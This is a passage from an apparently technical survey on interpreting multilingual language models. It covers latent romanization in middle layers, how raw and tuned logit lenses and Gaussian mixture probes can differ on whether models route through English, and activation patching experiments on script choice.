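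The same caution applies to Indian languages. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) reports that models asked to write a low-resource language often produce text that resembles a larger neighbouring language, such as Marathi or Hindi. Kashmiri outputs that a classifier labels as Hindi may be another example. This resemblance could arise in the last few layers, where the model selects output words, so it is weak evidence of how the model processes Konkani or Kashmiri input.

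Scandinavian languages provide a small test of whether a model passes through a related language inside its layers. *Language Defaults Before Content* found that when a model translated from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of Latin-script tokens rose from about 0.50 at layer 15 to 0.94 at layer 19, alongside a rise in English function words. Letters used in only one of two sister languages did not separate until layer 24. If the model had first produced the word in a sister language, that language's letters should have appeared earlier. The measure would miss any word without such letters, and the English input made an English stage more likely.

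Related languages can be useful when people build them into a system. *Pivot Language for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2025) used Hindi as an explicit step between Nepali and English because Hindi and Nepali share a script, much of their vocabulary and a similar word order. In *BhashaSetu* (2026), transferring knowledge from Hindi produced accuracy of up to 86% in Marathi, compared with 61% from English. These results show that a model can use information from Hindi to process related languages, but not that it does so without being made to.

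Adding a translation into a related language to the prompt does not always help either. In experiments on Konkani, a language of India's west coast, the researchers gave the model the input along with a Hindi or Marathi translation. Hindi gave no consistent advantage over Marathi, even though the model officially supported Hindi but not Marathi.

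## Romanized spellings in the middle layers

When a model writes in a non-Latin script, the lens sometimes shows the answer spelled phonetically in Latin letters before the native script appears. A Hindi speaker might likewise type *aap kaise hain* for आप कैसे हैं ("how are you?"), and *The Invisible Gap* (2026) points out that the Latin letters don't make it English. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) found pieces of such spellings inside several mostly English models and named the effect latent romanization.

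### "Door" in Arabic, layer by layer

In one of their examples, Llama-2-13B translates the French word for "door" into Arabic. The answer is باب, pronounced *bab*. The model writes a space and then the three letters one at a time, so the lens gives a separate reading for each of the four steps. The table gives the top token at each layer. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 39 is the last of 40.

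| Layer | Step 1: space | Step 2: ب (b) | Step 3: ا (a) | Step 4: ب (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–33 | door or gate | door or gate | door or gate | door or gate |
| 34 | door | door | abs | doors |
| 35 | door | door | ab | doors |
| 36 | Bab | door | ab | abs |
| 37 | space | door | ā | ب |
| 38–39 | space | ب | ا | ب |

Step 3 shows the effect most clearly. Up to layer 33, the lens decodes the English word "door", sometimes in the plural. At layers 35 and 36 it decodes "ab", the rest of *bab* after the first letter. At layer 37 it decodes only the next sound, and at layer 38 the Arabic letter. The "ab" is not an English translation, since it doesn't mean "door" in English, and it is not the final output, since the model writes only Arabic letters.

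In this example, the romanized stage comes after the English one. In step 2, where the model writes the first letter of the word, it goes straight from "door" to ب with no romanized stage.

### How often the spellings appear

Saji and colleagues measured the effect in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Georgian and Chinese. They used Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral-7B, and two versions of Gemma 2 9B, but did not test every language on every model. For Greek, Ukrainian, Amharic, Hebrew and Arabic, they inspected individual examples. The tasks were translation, repetition and cloze, with over 100 words each.

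They first converted each correct answer into Latin letters. For the Indian languages they used IndicXlit, a program that imitates how people usually romanize them. At the first writing step, any token that begins the romanized word counted as a match. At later steps, any token made of consecutive letters from the word counted, except at the last step, where the token had to end the word. They discarded words whose romanized tokens overlapped with those of the English or native-script word. Taken literally, this rule excludes *rassi*, Hindi for "rope", because *rassi* and "rope" both begin with "r".

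For each layer they then computed a latent fraction:

latent fraction = average over words of (steps with a romanized token above 0.1 ÷ all steps)

If a word takes four steps and one of them has a romanized token with a probability above 0.1 at layer 35, that word contributes 0.25 to the figure for layer 35.

The researchers analysed only the last ten layers, where readable spellings had appeared in their examples. Six of the seven languages, all except Chinese, showed latent romanization, mostly in the last six or seven layers. Latent romanization was more frequent in repetition than in translation or cloze tasks. When the instruction-tuned Gemma translated from English, the latent fraction was between 0 and 0.01 at the first step of a word and between 0 and 0.2 at the last step for most languages.

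Saji and colleagues describe romanization as a bridge between the concept space and the output language. The figures for the first step, where the model has to choose the word, fit this description poorly because at most about 1% of words had a romanized token at any given layer. By the last step, the rest of the word is already in the input in native script, and the model mostly has to finish spelling it. The romanized tokens may therefore reflect how the model gets from sounds to letters more than how it gets from a concept to a word.

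The count could be wrong in both directions. IndicXlit supplies one spelling, but people use several. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) describes word lists for 11 South Asian languages with an average of 2.8 attested spellings per word. If a model favours a different spelling, the count could miss it. A single "a" also counts as a match in the middle of any word that contains an "a", so some matches may be due to chance. Counting the pieces of an unrelated word in the same layers would show how many.

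Saji and colleagues also asked for translations in Latin letters instead of native script, and the target word appeared one or two layers earlier. For "flower" in Malayalam, the lens on Llama-2-13B decoded "push", the beginning of *pushpam*, and "poo", another word for flower. Part of this lead could come from the scoring, because it adds up all tokens that could begin the word, and a Latin spelling usually has more of them.

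### Native and romanized input

To compare the two scripts as input, the researchers used activation patching, copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see what changes in the output. For example, one prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the Hindi word for "elephant", and another for the Italian translation of the Malayalam word for "sun". The researchers would copy the hidden states at the end of the Hindi word, from a chosen layer onwards, into the Malayalam run. If the model then wrote the Italian for "elephant", the copied states carried that concept. They repeated this with the Hindi word in Latin letters.

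Over 200 samples, the probability of the copied concept followed almost the same curve for both scripts. The KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, was below 0.01. Averaging the states from several Indian languages gave the same result. Gemma 2 seems to get about as much usable meaning from romanized words as from words in native script. But two quite different hidden states can produce the same Italian word, and the experiment does not show that native-script input passes through a romanized form.

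Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found much less in common between the scripts. They looked for units (single neurons or learned features) that are active mainly for one language, using native and romanized versions of the same sentences separately. Of all the units found for a language, typically less than 30% appeared in both sets. This share rose slightly in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B but stayed low. Larger models showed the same separation even though they translated romanized text fairly well.

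The two findings are compatible because Verma and colleagues selected only language-specific units, which would exclude a unit that represents "elephant" in every language. Their comparison with English matters more for interpreting the lens. Romanized text shared almost no language-specific units with English, so these models do not seem to treat it as a kind of English.

A language with two standard alphabets allows a cleaner test of script. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses Serbian, where a fixed rule converts Cyrillic to Latin without losing information. According to *The Latin Substrate*, that study found the same sentence activates substantially overlapping features in both scripts.

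### Interventions on the choice of script

*The Latin Substrate*, published in May 2026 with Saji among its authors, extended the lens readings to transliteration, where a model rewrites a word in another script without translating it. In one example, Llama-2-13B had to write the Malayalam word for "tiger", *kaduva*, in Devanagari. The lens decoded "ka", "adu" and "va" in the upper layers before the Devanagari characters appeared.

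The main count covered about 130 Malayalam words and five target scripts (Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Greek) in five models from the Llama and Aya families. A romanized piece now had to be the top token as well as exceed 0.1. Even so, latent fractions were higher than in the RomanLens tasks. Transliteration is a task about sound, which makes the higher fractions less surprising. The result shows that models can use Latin letters to represent the sounds of a word, but not that they do so whenever they answer a question in Telugu.

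One of two methods for changing the output's script used a direction calculated separately for Hindi and Arabic. The average hidden states of romanized sentences were subtracted from those of the native-script versions. Adding the resulting direction or its reverse at every layer, at moderate strength, switched the script of Llama-3.1-8B's answers in most cases and largely preserved their meaning. An average of the Hindi and Arabic directions also turned Greek, Thai and Cyrillic output into Latin letters. Steering the other way produced different scripts, with Polish sometimes changing to Cyrillic and French to Arabic script.

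For the second intervention, they searched for the attention heads responsible (the components of a layer that bring in information from other positions) and found five between layers 20 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. They then replaced the output of these heads in a romanized Hindi run with their output from a Devanagari run. Doing this at every writing step switched all 70 test answers to Devanagari, and doing it only at the first step switched 36%. Replacing the output of five random heads switched none. The reverse replacement, from Devanagari to Latin letters, worked 77% of the time.

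Setting ten such heads to zero caused 20% of answers to Devanagari prompts to come out in Latin letters, while no romanized prompt produced an answer in Devanagari. The paper concludes that Latin script is the models' default and that native scripts depend on a small set of components. But the other 80% of answers stayed in Devanagari, so the models can also produce it without those heads.

These interventions are causal evidence about which script the model writes, but they do not show that the romanized pieces in the lens readings help produce the native letters. The paper's appendix describes the readings as "a decodability signal rather than direct causal evidence". A direct test would be to remove the part of the hidden state that points towards "ab" at layers 35 and 36 and check whether the model can still write ا.

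### Training text or tokenizer

Latent romanization may arise because the models were trained on a lot of romanized text. Such text is common. *The Invisible Gap* cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu messages were romanized. How much romanized text ends up in training data is less clear, because developers often filter web text with language classifiers that fail to recognize it. Models also tend to handle it worse than native script. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites a test on medical messages in six Indian languages where scores were 5 to 12 points lower for romanized text.

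The tokenizer could also be responsible. A Latin-letter token often covers several sounds, while many tokenizers split native scripts into single characters or bytes. In the Arabic example, the single token "ab" covers the word's two remaining sounds, which take two tokens in Arabic script. A hidden state that represents the rest of the word could therefore lie closest to "ab" because no Arabic token fits as well. Saji and colleagues suggest something similar. The effect is absent in Chinese, where common characters have their own tokens, which fits this explanation. But Chinese characters also indicate pronunciation much less than an alphabet does, and that could also explain the absence.

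Both explanations could be partly right. A model's training data must contain some link between the Arabic word and its Latin spelling before the model can produce "ab", although dictionaries and place names might be enough. The tokenizer would then determine how readily the lens shows that link.

Differences between languages could help to separate them. The table combines token counts for Llama-2's tokenizer from *RomanSetu* (Husain, Dabre and colleagues, 2024) with the number of romanized sentences that Benton and colleagues list for the cleaned version of MADLAD-400, a large collection of web text.

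| Language | Tokens per word, native | Tokens per word, romanized | Ratio | Romanized sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 7.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 million |
| Tamil | 12.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 143,000 |
| Malayalam | 12.9 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 77,000 |
| Gujarati | 18.4 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 5,400 |
| Marathi | 8.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 | none |

If training text is the main cause, Hindi should show the most latent romanization in Llama-2 and Gujarati far less. If the tokenizer is the main cause, Gujarati should show the most, and Marathi about as much as Hindi. Saji and colleagues ran Llama-2 on all of these languages except Marathi, but they don't explain why the intensity differs between languages. The sentence counts are only a rough guide, because they come from a different collection than Llama-2's training data and depend on a classifier that may have missed much romanized Marathi.

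Another test would use a tokenizer that favours native scripts. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared the same sentences in native and Latin script. Romanized Telugu took 0.25 times as many tokens as native Telugu with GPT-4's tokenizer, but 1.63 times as many with the tokenizer of Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages. If romanized pieces still appeared in Sarvam-1's upper layers, longer Latin tokens could not be the reason. If they disappeared, the tokenizer might still not be the reason, because Sarvam-1 was also trained on different text. The cleanest experiment would be to train small models on identical text with two tokenizers, then train them again with the romanized text removed.

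The distinction matters in practice for low-resource languages. Benton and colleagues found no romanized Kashmiri sentences in the two web collections they checked. If latent romanization depends on training text, it may be rare or absent in Kashmiri. Neither *RomanLens* nor *The Latin Substrate* tested Kashmiri, though *The Latin Substrate* warns that rarely romanized languages may behave differently.

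### How romanized words distort the counts

Most methods for assigning a decoded token to a language have no category for romanized Telugu or Hindi. A classifier that recognizes Telugu only in Telugu script has to give a romanized fragment another label. The "push" in *pushpam* would probably count as English, and "ab" could count as German. Even a token that looks like an English function word may be Hindi, because romanized Hindi uses "the" for थे ("were") and "to" for तो ("then").

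Classifiers trained to identify the language of romanized text do better, but they still make many mistakes. On a test covering India's official languages, the best earlier systems correctly identified nearly 99% of native-script sentences but just over 80% of romanized ones. Benton and colleagues raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 74.7% to 88.2% by training a classifier on some real examples and synthetic text with varied spellings. Hindi and Urdu remain easy to confuse because many of their words have the same Latin spellings. These results are for whole sentences, which are much easier to classify than decoded fragments.

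If a word list contains only native-script spellings such as దర్వాజా, a correct romanized word matches nothing and is counted as noise, which makes the model's knowledge of the language look weaker than it is. First-piece scoring can also count a romanized prefix as a match for an English word that starts with the same letters.

This problem has much less effect on evidence based on complete, correct English words. The "door" at layer 30, for example, could not be a romanized spelling of باب. The most doubtful English shares come from classifiers that label every token, particularly in about the last quarter of the layers, where romanized pieces are most common. Adding several romanized spellings of each answer to the word lists, and reporting those matches separately, would show how much of the apparent English is really Hindi or Telugu.

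## How a tuned lens changes the picture

Most of the lens readings so far come from the raw logit lens. Some of the English in them could be an artifact of the lens, because a layer may represent words in different directions from the ones the unembedding matrix uses. The tuned lens corrects for this, and researchers who use it often find less English or none. But the correction could remove a real English stage as well as a false one.

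### Correcting for drift between layers

The raw logit lens sets the updates from the remaining layers to zero. Belrose and colleagues made two changes to it to produce the tuned lens, one of which adds a constant vector b to stand in for the average of those updates.

The other change deals with drift, meaning that the model does not use the entries of a hidden state in the same way at every layer. Belrose and colleagues measured which directions vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B and found that the patterns grew less alike the further apart two layers were. Two entries with extreme values, which first appear at layer 4, hid this trend until the researchers removed them. To convert one layer's directions into those of the last layer, the tuned lens multiplies the hidden state by a matrix A:

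tuned lens(h) = lens(A · h + b)

where lens is the ordinary logit lens. A map that multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant is called affine. Each layer has its own A and b, together called a translator, and the same translator applies to every text in every language.

To train the translators, the researchers leave the model unchanged and run it on ordinary text. They then adjust A and b at each layer to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The measure of distance is the KL divergence,

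D = sum over all tokens t of p(t) · log₂(p(t) ÷ q(t))

where p is the final layer's distribution and q is the lens reading. Training starts with a translator that changes nothing, so the tuned lens begins as the raw one. It then runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Because the target is the model's own prediction and not the actual next word, a translator gains nothing by learning facts about the text that the model doesn't know.

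The tuned lens predicted text better than the raw lens and was much less biased towards particular tokens. This matters for multilingual models because the raw lens works badly on BLOOM, where the top token in more than half of the layers was often the current input token. These repeated tokens are in the language of the text, so they could partly explain why *LinguaMap* found no lean towards English in BLOOM.

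Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens relies on information that the model uses. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions that most affected the lens reading and erased each one from the model's hidden states. Directions with a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction affected the lens strongly but the model only weakly. This suggests that the tuned lens picks up information the model uses to produce its output, but the test does not show in which language, if any, a layer holds that information.

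### What the training can erase

Wendler and colleagues used the raw lens instead of a tuned lens, which is trained to turn every middle state into the final prediction. They argued that if a middle state corresponds to English and the final prediction is Chinese, this training would "optimize away" the English.

In the two-word example from the opening section, the middle state is (3, 0), which the raw lens decodes as "flower" with a probability of 0.77. The later layers move the state to (1, 3), which gives 花 a probability of 0.88. The raw lens's output has a KL divergence of about 1.4 bits from that final prediction, and the tuned lens is trained to reduce this divergence.

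The simplest solution is to leave A as it is and set b to (−2, 3). Since

(3, 0) + (−2, 3) = (1, 3)

the lens now gives 花 a probability of 0.88 at the middle layer, and the divergence falls to zero. The model's own state is still (3, 0), exactly as close to "flower" as it was before. Only the reading has changed.

A constant can do this only if the training text always continues in Chinese, because the same shift would spoil the readings for English text. But the matrix can make the shift depend on the hidden state. Suppose that a third number is 1 when the answer should be in Chinese and 0 when it should be in English, and that neither token vector uses it. A translator could then compute

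- new first number = first − 2 × third
- new second number = second + 3 × third

This turns (3, 0, 1) into (1, 3, 1), which decodes to 花, and leaves (3, 0, 0) unchanged, so it still decodes to "flower". A single translator therefore gets both languages right, provided the middle layer already encodes which language to output. Wendler and colleagues think their concept space does encode this.

The raw lens shows which token vectors a hidden state is closest to, while the tuned lens shows what an affine map can predict about the final output from that state. If the tuned lens produces a Chinese word at some layer, that layer already contains enough information to predict the word, but the model could still be going through an English-like stage.

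By the same reasoning, English that still appears with the tuned lens should be stronger evidence than English in the raw lens. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) report such English in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, which studies why Llama-3-8B often replies in English to people who write in another language. At each layer, they took the tuned lens's ten most probable tokens just before the model wrote a word and used fastText to label each token's language.

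Training a lens to match the final output does not always remove English from the earlier layers. For prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese, English tokens still dominated the early and middle layers. When the model replied in the right language, tokens of that language overtook English in the last few layers. This did not happen when the model switched to English.

It is less clear that these tokens belong to an intermediate stage. The model kept its whole reply in the right language for only 33% of the Arabic and Turkish prompts and 19% of the Chinese ones. English was a likely final output, so a lens trained to predict that output should show English in layers where the reply's language is not yet determined. The readings could then be early predictions of that language. Nie and colleagues also counted all English tokens, including those unrelated to the answer, and fastText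 is unreliable on single tokens. Checking for the correct English word, as in the Llama-2 experiments, would help separate an English concept from an expected English reply.

### The language of the lens's training text

A tuned lens also depends on the text used to train it. In the two-word example, a lens trained on text that always continues in Chinese applies a shift of (−2, 3) and would decode the state (3, 0) as 花. A lens trained on text that always continues in English applies no shift and would decode the same state as "flower".

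*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in real models. The researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B in Chinese for the capital of the UK, then read one hidden state at layer 26 with two lenses. The lens fitted on English text decoded "London", and the one fitted on Chinese text decoded 伦敦 (London).

Most of their tests used the Jacobian lens, a relative of the tuned lens. It estimates how small changes in a middle state affect the final state, averaged over a collection of texts, whereas the tuned lens trains a map to match the final prediction. They also tested ridge translators, which are more closely related to the tuned lens. Each fit in the table used 100 texts, and the percentages show how often two lenses gave different top tokens for the same hidden states.

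| Model and lens | Languages of the two fits | Earliest layer tested | Latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, Jacobian | English, Chinese | 100% | 64–65% |
| Ministral-3-8B, Jacobian | English, English | 8% | 4% |
| Ministral-3-8B, Jacobian | Chinese, Chinese | 10% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Jacobian | English, Chinese | 80% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Jacobian | English, German | 80% | 29% |
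| Qwen3.5-9B, ridge | English, Chinese | 91% | 24% |

In the second and third rows, which are the control, two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language almost always agreed, so chance differences between samples cannot explain the results in the other rows. The German row shows that the effect does not require a change of script.

The two lenses' top tokens can differ but still be in the same language, so He and colleagues checked which script appeared most often across the tested layers. For 39 of 80 prompts in Qwen, the most common script was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. Such splits were less common when each lens was tuned on 300 texts, though the top tokens still differed about as often. There were no splits for numbers and names whose expected tokens are the same in both languages.

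To see what the two readings had in common, they then broke down the rows of the unembedding matrix into features, which are directions that several tokens share, and found the feature that contributed most to each lens's top token. When the two Jacobian lenses disagreed, this feature was the same for both in 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral. For example, "London" and its Chinese equivalent, 伦敦, had the same top feature. This fits Wendler and colleagues' concept space rather well, since the meaning often stayed the same while the language depended on the lens.

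The experiment covered only English, Chinese and German, and its 100 short texts are very little text compared with the roughly 66 million tokens that Belrose and colleagues used. Its result is still a reason to distrust any language label from a fitted lens whose training text is unknown. Belrose and colleagues fitted their lens for the multilingual model BLOOM on the Pile, a mostly English collection. If the effect extends to low-resource languages, a lens fitted mostly on English could make the model's processing of Yoruba look more English than it is, while a lens fitted only on Yoruba could hide a real English stage.

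### A tuned lens for Indian languages

*Indic-TunedLens* (Panchal, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) trained a tuned lens on languages that most of this research omits. It used Sarvam-1, a 28-layer model built for Indian languages, and training text in Bengali, English, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. It tested the lens on multiple-choice questions in the same languages except Punjabi, with 215 to 277 questions in each.

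Indic-TunedLens is an ordinary tuned lens with one map per layer, shared by all eleven languages. The paper's wording is inconsistent, referring to both "a single affine transformation" and "language specific affine transformations", but its formula shows that the languages share a map, because the matrix and constant are indexed only by layer.

The languages with the most text have the most influence on a shared map. Panchal and colleagues call their training data balanced, but of the about 174 million rows they list, 91 million are Nepali, 17 million English, 7 million Telugu and fewer than 2 million Punjabi. If these counts are correct and training sampled each language in proportion to its row count, more than half of the examples were Nepali.

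The main measure is the share of token positions where a layer's top token matches the model's final prediction. With the raw lens, this share stayed below 2% up to layer 15 for most of the Indian languages and rose substantially only after layer 20. With the tuned lens, it reached 13% for English, 11% for Telugu and 10% for Gujarati at layer 1. It stayed between 3% and 6% for the Indian languages in layers 5 to 20.

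A second measure is the average rank of the correct token, where lower is better.

| Measure | Raw logit lens | Indic-TunedLens |
|---|---|---|
| Match with final prediction, early layers | below 2% up to layer 15 | 10–13% at layer 1 for the three best languages |
| Match with final prediction, middle layers | little before layer 20 | 3–6% |
| Average rank, most languages | 4–5 | 3.9–4.7 |
| Average rank, Malayalam | 4.5–5.8 | 4.2–4.8 |

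Even with the tuned lens, predictions from the middle layers failed to match the final token at 94% or more of positions. This supports a more modest claim than Panchal and colleagues' conclusion that meaningful interpretation is possible from layer 1 onwards. The peak at layer 1 could come largely from easy continuations, such as the second half of a common word, because the lens has very little context at that point.

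The raw lens's match rate drops sharply at the final layer, where it should be 100% because the raw lens there is the model's own output step. The researchers may have handled the last hidden state differently or compared the readings with something other than the model's prediction. The ranks are also odd, because a token that the raw lens puts first less than 2% of the time would normally have an average rank far above 5 in a full vocabulary. The ranks may be on a logarithmic scale or cover only a few candidates, so they are best read as a comparison between the two lenses.

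The evidence most relevant to English comes from a single Hindi question about market concentration. A standard tuned lens designed for mostly English models produced predictions skewed towards English tokens, while Indic-TunedLens increasingly produced meaningful Hindi tokens. Panchal and colleagues take this difference to mean that the English comes from a poor projection rather than from the model's own processing.

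That could be true, but their results would look the same if it were false. Indic-TunedLens learns to reproduce a final output that is in Hindi, so training rewards it for turning any English-like states into Hindi words. A higher match with the output shows that it learned to reproduce that output, but not whether the states were English-like to begin with. The same was true of the improved match in the two-word example.

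Sarvam-1 is also the wrong model for detecting an English stage. Telugu is low-resource in Llama-2 but not in Sarvam-1, which its developers optimized for Indian languages. Finding no English in Sarvam-1 would be unsurprising and would be weak evidence of how a mostly English model processes Telugu.

Assessing transfer to unseen languages requires testing the shared map on a language it was not fitted on. Panchal and colleagues could have done this by leaving Telugu out of the training text and testing on it. They suggest that including Punjabi only in training helps to assess transfer, but it doesn't, because the map was fitted on Punjabi and not tested on it.

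### Classifying hidden states by position

Some probes compare the position of a hidden state with those of states from texts in known languages, without decoding it. This is useful for low-resource languages because it needs no list of correct answers and works regardless of how many tokens a word takes.

The version that Bayazit and colleagues use is a Gaussian mixture. At each layer, they collected hidden states from up to 100 prompts per language and fitted a cloud of points, a Gaussian distribution, to each language. They first reduced the states to the directions that hold 98% of the variation. A cloud has a centre and a spread in each remaining direction. For a new state h,

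P(language) = density of that language's cloud at h ÷ sum of the densities of all clouds at h

A state near the centre of the Turkish cloud and far from the others gets a probability close to 1 for Turkish. If the state lies where the Turkish and English clouds overlap, both languages get a substantial probability.

These probabilities can be misleadingly extreme because the method treats the directions as independent and multiplies their contributions. Suppose each of 100 directions is 5% more likely under Turkish than under English. Together they make Turkish about 130 times as likely as English, or 99% against 1%. If many of the directions measure nearly the same thing, such as the script, the method counts the same evidence several times.

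The Gaussian mixture has a bias similar to the tuned lens's, because its labels come from the language of the input text. If every Turkish sentence passed through an English-like region at layer 20, the Turkish cloud at that layer would lie in the same region, since it is fitted to those sentences. The detour would then appear at most as overlap between the Turkish and English clouds, and the probe could still classify the sentences as Turkish if a small difference remained in some other direction.

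A probe can also mislead when the model barely knows the language. Yoruba text may produce distinctive hidden states because the tokenizer cuts it into unusual fragments. The probe would then identify Yoruba with high confidence, even though the hidden states might represent little more than unfamiliar text. The separate Yoruba cluster that Lim and colleagues plotted for Gemma 2 could have the same cause.

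### Three probes on the same hidden states

Bayazit and colleagues compared the raw lens, the tuned lens and the Gaussian mixture on up to 12 models and 27 languages. The models range from GPT-2 to Apertus-8B, which is strongly multilingual. The researchers did not have full figures for the training data, so they ranked the models mainly by their accuracy on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions in 44 languages.

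The test on natural text used 882 INCLUDE questions in ten languages other than English, as well as translated sentences. The researchers took hidden states from five positions starting at the middle of each prompt. With each of the two lenses, they generated a short continuation from every layer and used GlotLID, a language classifier, to identify its language. The Gaussian mixture classified the hidden states directly. At these positions the model is still processing the question, so the results concern how it handles ordinary text more than how it finds an answer.

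The tuned lens was fitted on web text with an equal number of examples from each of the 27 languages, so English made up less than 4% of the fitting text.

The raw lens gave English much more probability than the tuned lens or the Gaussian mixture did. With the tuned lens, the average probability shifted to the language of the question, which the Gaussian mixture also favoured. The Gaussian mixture differed most clearly from the raw lens between halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers. In Llama-3.1, for example, the raw lens still showed a lot of English there, while the Gaussian mixture already favoured the language of the question.

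Each of these readings has an explanation that does not involve the model's processing:

- The raw lens is biased towards some tokens, and drift makes its text hard to interpret in some models. GlotLID may label part of that text as English by default. English was in fact less prominent when the researchers counted only known translations of a word.
- The tuned lens learns to predict the next token, which is in the language of the question. Its balanced fitting text also gives it less reason to favour English than a mostly English collection would.
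- The Gaussian mixture learns to recognize the language of the input, which is again the language of the question.

Two of the three probes agree, but both were fitted to targets that favour the same answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence against English than it looks. Bayazit and colleagues make a similar point about the tuned lens and do not claim that any of the probes is the correct one.

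The Gaussian mixture does not always favour the input language, however. Its results differ a good deal between models:

| Model | INCLUDE accuracy | Confidence of the Gaussian mixture | Languages it chooses instead of the input language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | falls near the start, then recovers | English and others |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | high in nearly all layers | few choices with high confidence |
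| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | falls near the start, then recovers | English, for a limited stretch of layers |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | low until the late layers | almost entirely languages other than English |

In Aya-23, hidden states from non-English text temporarily came closer to the English cloud than to the cloud of their own language, even though the probe's design makes this result less likely. A word-based bias in the unembedding matrix cannot cause this, because the Gaussian mixture doesn't use that matrix. The result therefore independently supports some kind of English-like stage in Aya-23, but it is not evidence that this stage contains English words.

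The probes give very different results on OLMo-2. Its hidden states stay in clearly separate regions for each language almost throughout the model, yet decoding them still produces English in a fair number of cases. These results are compatible because a Turkish state can differ from every English state in hundreds of directions and still lie closer to the token "flower" than to any Turkish token.

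In Apertus, the raw lens and the Gaussian mixture both give English little probability on average in the late layers. On individual prompts, however, two probes often ranked different languages first. The Gaussian mixture sometimes gave one unrelated language more probability than the language of the question.

Instruction tuning made little difference to these results. Increasing the number of candidate languages from nine to 21 made the readings less confident, as expected, because the same total probability is divided among more languages.

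These experiments don't directly test languages such as Yoruba or Kashmiri. The 27 languages include Icelandic, Galician, Marathi and Urdu, but Bayazit and colleagues say they left out very low-resource languages. Their INCLUDE test uses only Arabic, Chinese, Finnish, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Averages could also hide weaker results for individual languages.

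### How the readings develop during training

Bayazit and colleagues used sentences in 21 languages to compare ten released copies each of OLMo-2 and Apertus, saved at points from about 210 billion to nearly 4 trillion training tokens. They also counted confident pivots, cases where a probe gives at least 60% to a language other than the text's.

In OLMo-2, the Gaussian mixture already separated the languages with high confidence in the earliest copy. The decoded language became definite more gradually, over roughly the first 20% to 30% of training. Confident pivots stayed rare with the Gaussian mixture but were moderately common with decoding, where they slowly increased. The model thus seems to have learned early to keep languages apart, and English-leaning readings became more common despite that separation.

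In Apertus, by contrast, the readings from both probes changed abruptly between about 20% and 40% of training. After that, the top language had a probability of around 0.9 in both probes' late-layer readings. Most of the change in both models was in the late layers, and the two probes often disagreed on the language throughout training.

The readings change a lot while the probes stay the same, which suggests that they aren't only artefacts of the probes. Something in the models changes, and the change differs between a mostly English model and a multilingual one. The experiment doesn't show which feature of the training is responsible, because OLMo-2 and Apertus also differ in their tokenizers and much of their data. Running it on a single model, with a language whose text appears only late in training, would be more informative about low-resource input.

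### A lens that could keep the pivot signal

An ideal lens would correct for drift without learning which language the output should be in. One way to approach this is to fit the lens on text that excludes the relevant languages. For Telugu-to-Chinese prompts, researchers could leave out Telugu, Chinese and English and use Spanish, Hindi and Finnish instead. Training would then never directly reward the lens for turning "flower" into 花, or for favouring English. If correct English words still appeared before the Chinese ones, they would be hard to attribute to the lens's training text.

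The results from Qwen and Ministral suggest that such a lens would be biased towards Spanish, Hindi or Finnish. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the test with different sets of languages and look for readings that stay the same. The matrix could also learn a general way of applying an instruction about the output language, which might also work for Chinese.

Another approach is to change what the training rewards. Researchers could use prompts with known answers and count a word in any language as correct:

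loss = −log(sum over languages of the probability of the correct word)

Suppose a layer gives "flower" a probability of 0.3 and 花 0.1, with the rest on unrelated words. Moving 0.2 from "flower" to 花 leaves their sum at 0.4, so the loss doesn't change. Training can lower the loss only by taking probability from unrelated words, so it doesn't directly push the lens to change the language. Training an ordinary tuned lens would do so if the final answer were 花.

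The new loss could still exaggerate an existing lead for English, because training would give a stronger push to words that already have more probability. Starting from the raw lens and penalizing large changes to it would limit this effect. Bayazit and colleagues used such a penalty for their tuned lens, but a very small one. The lens would also need word lists of similar quality in every language, and for low-resource languages the problem of words split into several pieces would return.

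The small model that Harrasse and colleagues trained on equal amounts of five languages, including English, could serve as a check on the new lens. If the lens showed a clear English lead in that model, the lens itself would be a likely cause.

No published study appears to have used either design to test for a pivot language. The study by He and colleagues comes closest because it varied the fitting language while keeping the hidden states fixed, but it fitted each lens on a single well-resourced language. Repeating the comparison with Telugu or Swahili input, and with lenses fitted on neither the input language nor English, would require no new model and only a modest amount of text.

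## Whether the English stage affects the output

A word can be decodable from a hidden state without affecting the output. In the three-number toy model, the state (3, 0, 9) decodes to "flower" because of the 3, while the 9 has no effect on the lens reading. Setting the 3 to 0 will remove "flower" from the lens reading. It will also spoil the output if the later layers compute 花 from the 3, but not if they compute it from the 9.

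Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases with a lens or a classifier of hidden states. They have to change a hidden state and see what happens to the output.

### Copying states and adding directions

Saji and colleagues used activation patching to compare native and romanized input. The run that supplies the hidden state is the donor, and the run whose state the researcher overwrites is the receiving run:

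h(receiving run, layer j) ← h(donor run, layer j)

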